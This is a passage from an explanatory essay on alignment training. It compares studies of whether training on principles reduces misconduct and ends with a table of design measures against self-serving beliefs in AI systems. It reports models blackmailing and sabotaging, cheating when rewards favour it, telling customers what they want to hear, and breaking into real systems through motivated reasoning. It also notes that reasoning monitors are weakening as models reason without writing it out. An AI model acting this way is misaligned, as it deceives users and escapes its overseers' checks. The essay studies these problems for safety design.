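The two accounts conflict less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the test could reduce measured misconduct without improving the model's behavior elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had such training, almost never blackmailed anyone, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The successes Kutasov's group reported came from the best of many datasets they tried against one kind of misconduct, while Lindsey's remark covers attempts that nobody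 had selected for success.

Other developers' results are mixed too. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about the principles the models were meant to follow. They found that two models given identical later training could adopt different values, depending on which principles the documents described. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that similar training on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs made little difference in realistic tests. Any effect it did have tended to disappear once the model had been trained to reason.

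Lindsey's caution deserves more weight on the problem of convenient beliefs. Kutasov and colleagues measured blackmail, sabotage and similar conduct, and a model could stop doing all of these and still be too optimistic about business plans. The benefits of their training survived later training on reward, but that reward was for harmless behaviour, which the principles also encouraged. They say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat if its rewards encourage cheating, and a reward for telling customers what they want to hear does encourage it.

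There is also direct evidence that current training doesn't prevent self-serving thinking. Anthropic names motivated reasoning as one of two alignment problems behind the incidents in which its models broke into real systems. Developers can look for such reasoning in what a model writes before it acts. But this check is becoming less reliable, because Lindsey reports that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning.

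Since the substitutes block different paths, a designer could combine several of them:

| Substitute | Example | Path it closes | Paths it leaves open | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate learning signals | DreamerV3 | Reward directly changing the world model | Choosing what to look at; favouring plans that the model overrates | Capacity spent on predicting things that don't matter |
| Frozen world model | A predictor whose numbers stay fixed during reward training | Any change to the model by reward | New estimates in the part that reward still trains | No new learning, and old mistakes remain |
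| Predictor with no stake in outcomes | Scientist AI | Reward for pleasing answers; selection of versions by their effects | Biased data; shared errors; agents built around the predictor | Cannot act by itself, and parts of the design don't exist yet |
| Write limits | Edits that need to pass a hidden test | Direct editing of weights or memory | Changes made by training; edits that the test doesn't cover; security failures | Slower learning and outdated notes |
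| Records of origin | Notes linked to their evidence | False notes that later pass for fact; repetition that passes for evidence | A reader that ignores the records | Storage and checking |
| Rewards for calibrated confidence | Scoring a stated confidence against the outcome | Reward for sounding certain | Questions without known answers; competing rewards for optimism | Needs reliable answers to score against |
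| Trained principles | Claude's constitution | Some self-serving conduct, including in unfamiliar situations | Rewards that conflict with the principles; contexts the training doesn't reach | Careful data, with uncertain results |
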